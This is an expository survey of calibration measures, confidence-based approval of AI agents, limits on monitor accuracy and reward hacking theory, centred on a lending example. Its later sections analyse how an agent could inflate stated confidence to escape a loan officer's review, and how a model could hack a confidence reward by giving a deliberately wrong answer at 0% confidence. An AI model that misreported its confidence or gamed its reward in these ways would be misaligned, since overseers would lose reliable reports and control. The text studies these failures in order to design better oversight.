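Three desiderata for a measure of calibration are in play. A measure is truthful if no strategy has a lower expected error than always reporting the true probability. It is complete if a calibrated forecaster's expected error shrinks to zero as forecasts accumulate, and sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's does not. (This is yet another meaning of "complete", unrelated to additive completeness.)

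A measure that is always zero is truthful and complete, but useless. The Brier score is truthful because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, but it isn't complete. A forecaster who correctly reports 50% for fair coin flips has a Brier score of 0.25 however many flips there are. Another who reports 30% for events that happen 10% of the time scores 0.13, despite being miscalibrated. The Brier score measures how good forecasts are overall, so by itself it doesn't show whether they are calibrated.

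### An approximately truthful measure

In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) introduced this notion of truthfulness and found that all the existing measures they checked, except proper scoring rules, were far from truthful.

One was smooth calibration error, which avoids sorting reports into separate groups. It multiplies each difference between outcome and report by a weight between −1 and 1, adds up the products and divides by T. The weights can depend on the report but can't change faster than the report does, and the error is the largest result that any such weights produce. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that a forecaster can game this measure for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, so the problem isn't limited to the three-block example. Before the division by T, the truthful forecaster's error grows at least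 in proportion to √T, while a strategic forecaster can hold it to a power of log T.

One remedy is to compute smooth calibration error on a random half of the forecasts and average over all the ways to choose that half. The strategic forecaster can still balance the full record, but not every random half of it. In the three-block example, the surplus or shortfall of positives among the sampled reports of 50% averages about 2.8 for the truthful forecaster and 2.1 for the strategic one, so the strategy lowers the error by about a quarter instead of eliminating it. In general, the truthful forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest expected error any strategy can achieve.

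### Exact truthfulness for batches

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) presents an exactly truthful measure for a simpler setting, where the forecaster submits all forecasts before seeing any outcome and the outcomes are independent.

The three-block strategy doesn't work in a batch, but ECE still rewards vagueness. In one example, the true probabilities all differ and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Each truthful report then forms its own group, where the fraction of positives is 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least 33 percentage points. Always reporting 50% gives an ECE close to zero if the batch is large.

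The usual remedy is to put similar reports into the same bin, but this only reduces the problem. Suppose 1,000 loans have default probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the lender uses ten bins. A truthful forecaster then has an average ECE of about 3 percentage points, while a forecaster who reports 50% for every loan has an average of about 1.

Vague reports do better because they make larger groups, in which more of the random variation cancels out. Among 100 coin flips, the number of heads differs from 50 by about 4.0 on average. If we split the flips into two groups of 50, the average difference is about 2.8 in each, for a total of 5.6. Squaring the differences removes this advantage, because the variances of independent events add up. The average squared difference is 25 for the whole group and 12.5 for each half, so the total is the same either way.

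Hartline and colleagues use this fact in their averaged two-bin calibration error. It picks a random threshold between 0 and 1 and splits the forecasts into those below it and those at or above it. In each bin it adds up the differences between report and outcome and squares the sum. It then adds the two squares, divides by T², and averages over all thresholds. If the true probabilities are pₜ, then

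expected error = error if pₜ replaced each outcome + (1/T²) × Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ)

The first term is zero for truthful reports and never negative. The second is due to chance and doesn't depend on the reports, so no misreport can score better than a truthful report. The second term shrinks to zero as the batch grows, which makes the measure complete. Hartline and colleagues prove that it is also sound.

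Truthful measures also seem to give steadier comparisons between models. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to forecasts with many possible outcomes and tested it on image classifiers. Switching from 2,000 bins to 5 in the usual binned error reversed the relationship between the classifiers' accuracy and their measured calibration. This relationship was much more stable under the truthful measures.

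The measure may not be exactly truthful when outcomes are not independent. Suppose two loans each have a 50% chance of default, but will either both default or both be repaid. Reporting 45% for one and 55% for the other, instead of 50% for both, lowers the expected two-bin error by about 5%, because the threshold sometimes falls between the reports and separates the two losses. A lender whose borrowers all depend on the same economy therefore can't count on exact truthfulness.

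### Why exact truthfulness is impossible in sequence

The two-bin measure stops being truthful when outcomes arrive between forecasts, because the forecaster can then choose the next forecast's bin based on earlier outcomes. In the three-block example, the strategic forecaster's two-bin error is zero. Gokul and colleagues prove that no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful for sequential forecasts.

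The proof is easiest for a symmetric measure, which depends only on how often each combination of report and outcome occurs, not on the order. Suppose 10 fair coin flips are followed by 10 events that are certain to happen. With probability 1 in 1,024, none of the flips comes up heads. A truthful forecaster will then have reported a 50% chance of heads ten times without a single head, and will go on to report 100% for ten events that all happen. The 50% reports will look badly miscalibrated.

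A strategic forecaster reports truthfully unless all ten flips come up tails, in which case it keeps reporting 50% for the ten certain events. Half of its 20 reports of 50% are then followed by positives, so its record looks perfectly calibrated. With enough rounds, a measure that distinguishes calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts has to give this record a lower error than a truthful forecaster's. The two forecasters have the same error on every other sequence of flips, so the strategic one has a lower expected error.

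One might try to avoid this with a measure that depends on the order of the forecasts, for example by giving early ones more weight. Gokul and colleagues rule this out with a hybrid argument, which turns one kind of record into another a single round at a time. In the first kind, every report is 50% and every outcome is a coin flip, so the reports are calibrated. In the second, the outcomes are also coin flips, but the report is 50% when the outcome is negative and 100% when it is positive. These reports are miscalibrated because the outcome is never positive when the report is 50%.

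With enough rounds, a complete and sound measure gives the second kind of record a higher expected error. If we replace the rounds one by one, at least one replacement must therefore raise the error. That replacement changes the report from 50% to 100%, and only when the round's outcome is positive. So after some history, reporting 50% for a positive outcome gives a lower error than reporting 100%.

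To make 100% the truthful report, Gokul and colleagues set the true probabilities so that this history can arise by chance under truthful reporting, the next event is certain, and the remaining events are coin flips. A forecaster who reports 50% for the certain event when that history occurs, and is truthful otherwise, then scores better than one who is always truthful. All the events are independent, so the impossibility result doesn't depend on hidden patterns in the outcomes.

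Gokul and colleagues also show that exact truthfulness limits how much a measure can separate a miscalibrated forecaster from a calibrated one. If an event always has a 75% chance, an exactly truthful measure can give a forecaster who keeps reporting 50% at most three times the expected error of one who keeps reporting 75%, so the first error can't stay large while the second shrinks to zero. For the Brier score, the errors are 0.25 and 0.1875.

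### How small the gain can be

The proof guarantees only a tiny gain from misreporting, because the forecaster has to wait for a rare history. If Δ is the difference in expected error between the two kinds of record, some strategy gains at least

2^(2−T) × Δ / T

For 100 forecasts and a measure that runs from 0 to 1, the guaranteed gain from misreporting is at most about 3 × 10⁻³². Replacing the fair coin with a biased one gives a larger guarantee, but it still shrinks quickly as the number of forecasts grows. ECE can reward misreports far more than this, so a better measure is needed to bring the gain close to the minimum.

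Gokul and colleagues construct one from smooth calibration error:

error = max(smooth calibration error − T^(−α), 0) + T^(−α) × Brier score

where α is a number between 0 and ½ that the overseer chooses. The first term ignores errors small enough to be bad luck. A truthful forecaster hardly ever exceeds this threshold, so there is almost nothing to gain by repairing the record. The Brier term ensures that every strategy has some error, since nobody can predict a coin flip perfectly. As a result, the truthful forecaster's expected error is at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64) times that of the best strategy, once T is large enough. This factor tends to 1 as forecasts accumulate, and the measure stays complete and sound.

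In exchange, the measure hardly penalizes moderate miscalibration. With α = ¼ and a million forecasts, misreporting can lower the expected error by less than one part in a trillion, but the threshold is 3.2 percentage points, so a forecaster whose reports were all 3 points too high would receive almost no penalty. With 40,000 forecasts, the threshold is 7 points and the possible gain from misreporting is about 3%. With 500, the threshold would be 21 points and the proof gives no useful guarantee. A version based on a related measure, kernel calibration error, needs less data. With 10,000 forecasts and a threshold of 0.1, it limits the gain to less than 0.01%.

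### Measures that protect people who act on forecasts

The conflict is much larger if a low error must also guarantee good decisions. Qiao and Zhao (2025) study such measures in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*. A measure is decision-theoretic if a low error ensures that anyone who acts on the forecasts does nearly as well as if they had used the best single forecast every time.

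A calibration measure that also rewards truthful reports must change sharply in response to tiny changes in the reports. Suppose a weather service reports a 49.9% chance of rain on every day that turns out wet and 50.1% on every day that turns out dry, with equally many of each. Anyone who takes an umbrella only when the chance is above 50% is wrong every day. Yet moving each report by 0.1 percentage points, to 50%, would have made the forecasts perfectly calibrated.

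Qiao and Zhao show that every complete and decision-theoretic measure of calibration can penalize truthful forecasts much more than untruthful ones. They construct a sequence of T events whose true probabilities are all very close to 50%. Each positive outcome slightly raises the later probabilities, and each negative outcome slightly lowers them. By the end, every truthful forecast below some threshold was followed by a positive outcome, and every one above it by a negative outcome. Under any such measure, the truthful forecaster's total error is then proportional to T, while always reporting 50% keeps it to about √T.

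Few real events are arranged so precisely. Qiao and Zhao show that if random noise slightly changes each true probability, the conflict largely disappears for their new measure, which also uses random halves of the record. Noise doesn't remove the conflict for every decision-theoretic measure. Under an older one, U-Calibration, a forecaster can reduce the measured error almost to zero by reporting 40% and 60% for events whose chances are near 20% and 80%.

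### Scoring an AI system's forecasts over time

An overseer who scores an AI system's forecasts should first check whether the system sees outcomes before it makes later forecasts. An agent that remembers its record can try to offset earlier calibration errors with later forecasts. A model with no access to earlier results can't use the three-block strategy, though training it to lower its ECE could still teach it to give vague reports. Loan default forecasts are close to a batch if the lender makes them all before any borrower has had time to default.

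The simplest approach is to base rewards on the Brier score and use calibration only to diagnose problems. The Brier score judges each forecast separately, so earlier bad luck doesn't change the best report. The forecasting benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the Brier score because it is proper. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports both the Brier score and ECE for AI forecasters, and notes that a lower ECE doesn't necessarily mean a lower Brier score. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) computes ECE separately for each turn of a conversation. That can show where a model is overconfident, but it would be risky as a reward because, as *CALIBER* (2026) points out, a model can look well calibrated by always stating its average accuracy.

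Even the Brier score is not enough if the system can influence the event it forecasts, as when a model states its confidence in its own answer. An honest model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21. It could reduce this to zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* and find that it can arise in training on practical datasets.

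*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) addresses this by adding a reward for being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and the Brier penalty is subtracted, an honest model with a chance p of being right expects p − p(1 − p) = p² points, so it always gains by giving its best answer. But Tan and colleagues show that the scheme fails if the penalty counts more than the reward. If the penalty had three times the weight, a model with a 50% chance of being right would expect −0.25 points for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberate mistake.

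## Can an overseer act on a system's stated confidence without distorting it?

An overseer who grants permission based on a system's stated confidence gives the system a reason to overstate it, even under a strictly proper scoring rule. The overseer can often still make the right decisions by raising the approval threshold to compensate. But the stated confidence won't equal the system's own probability, which matters if anyone else uses the number.

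In the lending case, suppose a refusal goes out immediately if the agent reports high enough confidence that a later audit would uphold it. Otherwise, a loan officer takes over the case. The audit covers every proposal, so the agent's report receives a score either way. The distortion can arise with a single report, unlike the gaming of calibration measures.

### Why approval rewards exaggeration

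Let p be the true probability that the audit would uphold the refusal, r the confidence that the agent reports, and q(r) the chance of approval after that report. The lender uses the Brier score with weight β, and approval is worth γ to the agent. Leaving out an amount that doesn't depend on the report, the agent's expected payoff is

−β(r − p)² + γq(r)

At r = p the first term is flat, so a tiny exaggeration costs almost nothing. If q is rising there, the same exaggeration improves the chance of approval, so honesty isn't optimal. For a smooth approval rule, setting the slope of the payoff to zero gives the best report:

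r = p + (γ/2β) × q′(r)

Only a rule with q′ = 0 everywhere keeps all reports honest, and such a rule ignores the report.

Suppose γ/β is 0.04, so approval is worth as much to the agent as avoiding a 20-point error in its report. If the chance of approval equals the reported confidence, q′ is 1 and reports are 2 points too high (except near 100%, where they hit the maximum). The lender could subtract the 2 points. With a sharp bar, the distortion is larger and harder to undo. An agent below the bar gains γ by reporting exactly the bar and loses β times the squared distance to it, so it exaggerates whenever it is within √0.04 = 0.2 of the bar. A bar at 70% therefore lets through every proposal with a true probability above 50%.

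Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analysed the general problem, in which the forecaster has a stake in the decision. In the paper's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. The mayor can reduce the incentive to exaggerate by keeping secret how high the chance of rain must be for the hall to be chosen. Some incentive remains, because the forecaster can still guess roughly where that threshold is.

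### Forecasts that nobody tests

Even a forecaster with no stake in the decision may have a reason to lie if the decision determines which forecasts get tested. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a decision maker who always takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives the forecaster the right incentives, but they constructed an asymmetric one that does.

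*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind energy. The latest forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays for improvements on the latest forecast, measured by a quadratic score, but it can test only the forecast for the option it chooses.

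If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the expert improved only the solar forecast. If the expert is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the expert can expect to earn 2/9. The company then makes the worse investment, and nobody tests the lie about wind.

The company can remove this incentive by choosing at random. Suppose it picks the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and divides the expert's payment by the probability of the option it picked. An option with a 10% chance then pays ten times as much, so the expert's expected payment is the same as if the company tested both forecasts. In general, if φⱼ is the probability of action j and Sⱼ is the expected score for its forecast,

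Σ φⱼ × (Sⱼ/φⱼ) = Σ Sⱼ

The honest expert expects 0.22. The lie about wind now costs 0.32, so the lying expert expects −0.10.

Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has some chance of being selected. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters don't need to know these probabilities in advance, provided they trust that none is zero. The company must therefore sometimes take an action it expects to be worse, a drawback that *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid. If the company did this only once in a thousand decisions, it would have to multiply the payment by a thousand on those occasions.

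Another repair is to ask for less information. Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can often get an honest recommendation from a single expert without choosing at random. For example, the company could ask for the best option and its chance of profit, then award 1 point for a profit and subtract the Brier penalty. This scoring rule encourages the expert to recommend the option with the highest chance and state that chance honestly, just as it encourages a model to give its best answer with honest confidence. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2020 that when reports drive the decision, the decision maker can get an honest report of only the recommended action's expected value. The company would learn that wind has a 40% chance of profit, but not how much worse solar is.

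These repairs wouldn't work if the expert owned shares in a wind company, because they correct only the payment for forecasts, not any other stake the expert has in the decision. Lovén and colleagues make the same point about AI agents for which approval is valuable in itself.

### Removing the stake

Boutilier solves this by subtracting the agent's stake from its payment. The lender would pay the agent its Brier score and deduct γ whenever the lender approves a proposal. The deduction cancels the agent's gain from approval, so honesty is optimal again. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the reporter's stake.

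The lender has to know the stake to deduct it exactly. If an estimate removes only 90% of γ, the maximum exaggeration falls only from 20 points to 6, because it is the square root of the remaining ratio, which falls from 0.04 to 0.004. The deduction may also be impossible if the agent's rewards were fixed during training and the lender has no way to charge it. A developer who still controls the training can reduce the reward for approval directly.

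The other way to remove the stake is to have a different system report the confidence. Lovén and colleagues describe an arrangement in which one system proposes actions and a second, the critic, states the confidence. The critic's training rewards only accuracy, so approvals don't increase its reward. However, it needs as much information as the first system about the chance of success.

A critic can have a good Brier score and still be a poor basis for deciding which proposals to approve. Suppose its reports have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. These errors add only 0.0025 to the average Brier penalty. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they put about 4% of proposals on the wrong side of the bar. The lender should therefore test the critic on cases close to the bar, where errors change the decision.

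### The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma

Lovén and colleagues extend the problem to agents that also choose what to propose. Their Behavioral Credibility Trilemma concerns three desirable properties. Helpfulness means the agent always chooses the action with the highest task reward. Pointwise calibration means each report equals the true probability of success. Full autonomy means the overseer approves every action. No agent can have all three if, on some tasks, the most helpful action is less likely to succeed than the overseer requires for approval.

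Suppose an agent can act alone only if it reports at least a 90% chance that its action will pass the audit, and the most helpful action for some applicant is a refusal with a 75% chance of passing. If the agent proposes the refusal and honestly reports 75%, it has to wait for the loan officer. If it reports 90%, it can act alone, but its report is false. It could also ask the applicant for another payslip and honestly report 98%, but that is less helpful. The proof is essentially this argument, that with each option the agent gives up acting alone, reporting honestly or taking the most helpful action.

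An overseer can accept the theorem's conclusion that an honest agent has less than full autonomy. A lender that sets a confidence bar already wants some proposals to go to a loan officer. But the agent may misreport its confidence to avoid that review, and it does so whenever approval is worth more to it than the penalty for reaching the bar.

The trilemma also depends on a strict definition of calibration. Suppose half of an agent's proposals have a 99% chance of success and half have an 85% chance. If it reports 92% every time, it is calibrated in the ordinary sense, always exceeds the 90% threshold, and never has to choose a less helpful action. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge this loophole but rightly reply that such reports are useless for deciding which proposals to approve.

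### The experiment with 540 configurations

Lovén and colleagues tested the predicted distortion by selecting among a language model's answers. The main model, Qwen-2.5-7B, answered 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They measured its confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. For each question, a program picked from up to 32 answers the one with the best combination of Brier score, calculated using the correct answer, and a bonus for confidence above the bar. The 540 configurations combined six numbers of answers, six sizes of bonus, three bars and five random seeds.

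With no bonus, picking the best of 32 answers halved the Brier penalty compared with a single answer. Adding the largest bonus raised the penalty by 41% (Cohen's d = 1.10, meaning the average change was 1.1 times its standard deviation across questions). Exaggeration grew with the size of the bonus, then levelled off. With the bar at 70%, the chosen confidence was between 70% and 80% for about 66% of the questions the model usually got wrong, compared with 19% without selection.

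The largest reported effect is the least informative. Exaggeration was much greater on hard questions than on easy ones (d = 5.35), but the difference was even larger when the program picked answers at random (d = 6.47). It therefore reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard questions. Random picking did remove the other effects.

All five of the study's statistical tests led to the same conclusions for two more models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B. The increase in the Brier penalty had an effect size (d) of 0.76 for Gemma and 1.06 for Yi. Exaggeration increased significantly with the size of the bonus in both models, but the trend was weaker than for Qwen. Lovén and colleagues disclose that they revised two of the five tests after initially specifying them, and they archived both versions.

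The experiment is weak evidence about how AI agents behave. No model learned to seek approval or had any information about the 70% confidence threshold. Instead, a program with an explicit bonus for confidence above that threshold predictably chose answers that exceeded it. The experiment does show that a model's answers ordinarily vary enough for such selection to work. It provides little evidence about stated confidence, because the confidence levels the models stated were unusable. In an earlier run, 93% of the chosen answers came with a stated confidence of 100% and the rest with 95%, whether they were right or wrong. The models were also small by 2026 standards.

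Whether ordinary training would produce the exaggeration depends on how much the agent's reports vary. With γ/β = 0.04 and a bar at 90%, an agent whose proposal has a true probability of 75% loses 0.0025 by reporting 80% instead of the truth and 0.0196 by reporting 89%, but gains 0.0175 by reporting 90%. Training in small steps could therefore leave the agent honest, because every small exaggeration lowers its reward. If its reports vary randomly, some will reach the bar by chance and receive a higher reward, which pushes the average report upwards. Lovén and colleagues prove this for a class of symmetric random variation that includes the normal distribution, and give examples of skewed variation where it fails.

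### A raised bar

Lovén and Tarkoma ask which approval rule is best for an overseer who knows that the agent will exaggerate. Suppose the lender gains $3,000 when the audit upholds a refusal and loses $7,000 when the audit overturns one, compared with leaving the case to the loan officer. The lender breaks even when the probability that the audit will uphold the refusal is 0.7, because 0.7 × 3,000 = 0.3 × 7,000. The lender therefore wants to approve every proposal above 0.7 and none below.

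It can do this by setting the bar where an agent with a true probability of exactly 0.7 would be indifferent between honesty and exaggeration:

bar = break-even probability + √(γ/β) = 0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9

| True probability | Penalty for reporting 90% | Value of approval | Report | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1600 | 0.04 | 50% | No |
| 0.69 | 0.0441 | 0.04 | 69% | No |
| 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 90% | Yes |
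| 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 90% | Yes |
| 0.95 | Not needed | 0.04 | 95% | Yes |

When the true probability is 0.69, the agent would lose slightly more by exaggerating enough to reach the bar than it would gain from approval, so it reports honestly and the case goes to the loan officer. At 0.75, the agent gains by exaggerating, but the lender wants to approve the proposal anyway. The lender makes every decision as it would have if it had known the true probability.

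If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the lender gains an average of $450 per proposal, the most any rule could achieve. With a naive bar at 70%, it would gain only $250, because it would also approve proposals with true probabilities between 50% and 70%. Approving each proposal with a chance equal to the reported confidence would add only 2 percentage points to most reports, but the lender would lose about $210 per proposal, which is worse than approving none.

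No approval rule can make all these decisions correctly and also keep the reports honest. To keep out agents just below 0.7, the rule must never offer them a chance of approval worth more than the penalty for the report that earns it. So for any report r between 0.7 and 0.9,

0.04 × q(r) ≤ (r − 0.7)²

The right-hand side reaches 0.04 only at r = 0.9, so the rule can't guarantee approval for any lower report. An agent at 0.75 should always be approved, but it must report at least 0.9 to guarantee that. Lovén and Tarkoma call the miscalibration endogenous because the overseer's own best rule creates it.

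A lender can set the bar without knowing how many future proposals will be good or bad. The bar does depend on the scoring rule, and would be about 82% with a logarithmic score and the same break-even probability and ratio.

### The critical slope

A reviewer might prefer that the chance of approval rise gradually with the reported confidence instead of jumping suddenly at 90%. Lovén and Tarkoma show that a gradual rule can be just as good if it is steep enough. The critical slope is the minimum steepness a rule needs at its steepest point to allow every decision to be correct.

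For the Brier score, the critical slope is 10. It is set by an agent whose belief is just above 70%, which must find it worthwhile to raise its report all the way to 90%. As the report approaches 90%, each extra point of confidence adds 2 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.4 points to the agent's expected Brier penalty. Each extra point in the chance of approval offsets only γ/β = 0.04 points of that penalty, so the chance of approval has to rise by 0.4/0.04 = 10 points for each point of confidence.

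One such rule never approves a report of 80% or lower, then raises the chance of approval in a straight line to 100% at a report of 90%. An agent that is 75% confident still reports 90%. For an agent that is 69% confident, the best exaggeration is to report 89%, which gives it a 90% chance of approval. That chance is worth 0.036, less than the 0.04 the agent would lose by exaggerating, so it stays honest.

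Falling slightly short of the critical slope does little harm. With true probabilities spread evenly, a well-designed rule with a maximum slope of 9 loses about 14 cents of the $450. With a maximum slope of 5, it loses about $28, and an agent whose true probability is 75% reports 85% and wins approval half the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, for small shortfalls, the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall, so a lender with good reasons for a gentler rule has little reason to worry about narrowly missing the critical slope.

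### When the stake is unknown or varies

The lender can work out its break-even probability from its own costs, but γ/β depends on how the agent was trained. If the lender keeps the approval threshold at 90%, the lowest true probability that leads to approval is 0.9 − √(γ/β).

| Actual γ/β | Lowest true probability approved | Average loss per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | $200 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | $50 |
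| 0.03 | 0.73 | $4 |
| 0.04 | 0.70 | $0 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | $3 |
| 0.09 | 0.60 | $50 |

Moderate errors cost the lender little because the proposals it misjudges are close to break-even. But if the agent is indifferent to approval, raising the bar costs the lender $200 per proposal, the same as keeping the naive bar when the agent exaggerates. The lender shouldn't raise the bar without evidence that the agent exaggerates.

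The reports themselves can provide this evidence. If the theory is right, reports should cluster at the bar and leave a gap of width √(γ/β) just below it. A gap from 70% to 90% would suggest that γ/β is 0.04. The lender can also compare reports with audit results. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 audits are enough to detect a 10-point exaggeration with a 5% risk of error in each direction, but a 1-point exaggeration could take 60,000.

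The lender can't make every decision correctly with a single bar if the stake varies between proposals. Suppose γ/β is 0.01 for half of them and 0.09 for the other half, perhaps because the agent's training gave more weight to large loans. With true probabilities spread evenly in both halves, the best single bar is still 90%, but the lender loses $50 per proposal. That bar is too strict for the first half, which needs 80%, and too lenient for the second, which needs 100%. Using these separate bars removes the loss if the lender can tell the two kinds of proposal apart.

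When γ/β is above (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, no bar is high enough. At 0.16, for example, every agent above 0.6 gains by reporting 100%. Lovén and Tarkoma propose approving reports of 100% only some of the time, here 56%, which reduces the value of approval until only agents above 0.7 exaggerate. This puts the cut-off in the right place but turns away 44% of the good proposals. In the lending example, it gains about $250 per proposal, compared with $400 for approving every report of 100%, because a few bad approvals near break-even do less harm than many missed good ones. Increasing the weight on accuracy or reducing the reward for approval would be better still, because a bar could then work again.

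### When other people use the report

The raised threshold protects only the approval decision. Suppose the lender's finance department uses the same reports to decide how much money to set aside for overturned refusals. It would expect the audit to overturn 10% of the proposals reported at 90%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 70% and 90%, the audit will overturn 20%, and the department will have set aside half of what it needs.

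The lender can correct the average by telling the department to read 90% as 80%. This restores calibration in the ordinary sense, but the department still can't tell a refusal with a 71% chance of surviving from one with an 89% chance, because the agent reported the same number for both. Lovén and Tarkoma give other cases where the number itself matters, such as a clinician reading a triage score, an analyst averaging several forecasts, or an insurer setting a premium.

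In such cases a separate critic is worth its cost if its reward doesn't depend on approvals. The lender can then set the threshold at the break-even probability of 70% and give the finance department the same reports. Without such a critic, the department should estimate its losses from past audits instead of the agent's stated confidence.

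## When does an oversight signal stop carrying the information the overseer needs?

An oversight signal stops carrying the information an overseer needs when good and bad behaviour look the same in it. Sometimes they look the same from the start, so no judge can do better than guess. In other cases, the signal is informative until training rewards the system for making it look good. For example, an agent may inflate its confidence to win approval. The same can happen to human ratings and to the reasoning models write before they answer.

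### When the evidence never held the answer

Suppose the lender's agent must phone each applicant's employer to confirm the applicant's income. The reviewer wants to know whether the agent called, but sees only the log.

| Log entry | Agent made the call | Agent skipped the call |
|---|---|---|
| "Income confirmed", with a contact's name | 20% | 10% |
| "Income confirmed" | 70% | 60% |
| No entry | 10% | 30% |

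The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. Here "no entry" has a probability of 10% in one column and 30% in the other. No other set of entries has a larger gap, so the TV is 0.2.

A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the skipped calls that it flags and the genuine calls that it passes. (Ordinary accuracy would favour a monitor that approves everything, if skipped calls are rare.) If P₀ is the distribution of evidence under good behaviour and P₁ the distribution under bad behaviour, then

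balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV(P₀, P₁)

With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 60%. The reviewer can reach it by flagging every case with no entry, which catches 30% of skipped calls and passes 90% of genuine ones.

To prove the bound, let A be the set of evidence that the monitor flags. The monitor's balanced accuracy is ½[P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)], which equals ½ + ½[P₁(A) − P₀(A)], and by definition P₁(A) − P₀(A) can't exceed the TV. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) states this classical result for AI oversight. The bound applies to every monitor that sees only the given evidence, however capable it is.

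If the total variation distance is zero, the limit is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The reviewer who saw the same attribution for three different loan models was in this position.

A more capable reviewer can't raise the limit that the log sets on accuracy. A summary of the log can't raise it either, because a reviewer with the full log could write the same summary. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the log to raise it. For example, if phone records show a call in 95% of the cases where the agent made one and in 5% of the cases where it didn't, the reviewer can be right 95% of the time using the records alone.

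More evidence of the same kind helps only if the total variation distance (TV) between the two log distributions is above zero. Suppose an agent either always makes the call or always skips it. Among 50 logs, the reviewer expects about 5 missing entries from a diligent agent and 15 from a negligent one. Flagging agents with at least 10 missing entries gives a balanced accuracy of about 97%. But if both kinds of agent produced logs with the same distribution, collecting more logs would not help the reviewer tell them apart.

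### Why almost any reward can be hacked

Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a high reward, a number that a program or person gives to the system's behaviour. The reward is usually a proxy for the outcome the designer wants, because that outcome is hard to measure. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward in a way that leads to a poor outcome. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

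They ask when a proxy rules out hacking altogether. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that the policy π earns on average. The true reward J₁ and the proxy J₂ are hackable if there are two available policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that switching from π′ to π improves the proxy but makes the outcome worse.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot must either always or never clean each room. The uncounted kitchen is worth no more than either of the counted rooms, so the proxy never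 reverses the owner's preference.

This proxy becomes hackable once the robot can randomise. Suppose the robot cleans each room on a random 50% of days. If it then raises the attic to 60% and cuts the kitchen to 30%, its proxy reward rises by an average of 0.1 points a day, while the owner loses an average of 0.1 points a day.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward can be hacked unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result holds when all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) are available.

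The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum. For each action in each situation, we multiply the reward by how often the policy takes that action, and add the results. If two rewards lead to different rankings of policies, some small shift in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, as it did for the robot. If a policy gives every action some probability, its frequencies can shift slightly in any direction the environment allows.

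For the same reason, it doesn't help to consider only policies that are close to optimal, or only those that rarely act at random. Both sets still have room for small shifts in every direction.

Restricting the choice to a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment, avoids this impossibility. For any true reward, there is then an unhackable proxy that is not trivial and does not give the same ranking as the true reward. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward until two policies it ranked differently become tied. The resulting proxy no longer distinguishes between those policies, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line.

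A lender who picks one of five finished models is choosing from a finite set, so the theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists but doesn't identify it. To confirm that a particular proxy is safe, the lender would need to know the true ranking of the five models, which would make the proxy unnecessary.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument to simulations. A simulation is exploitable if one policy does better than another in it but worse in reality. With a large enough set of policies, every nontrivial simulation is exploitable unless it ranks policies exactly as reality does. Restricting the choice to finitely many policies doesn't always prevent this. But the paper derives a planning horizon within which no serious reversal in ranking can occur, provided the simulation is reasonably accurate and the overseer ignores small losses.

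Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict. It counts any reversal, however small the loss, and it counts policies that have a low proxy reward and an excellent outcome, even though training is unlikely to find them. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes a weaker one.

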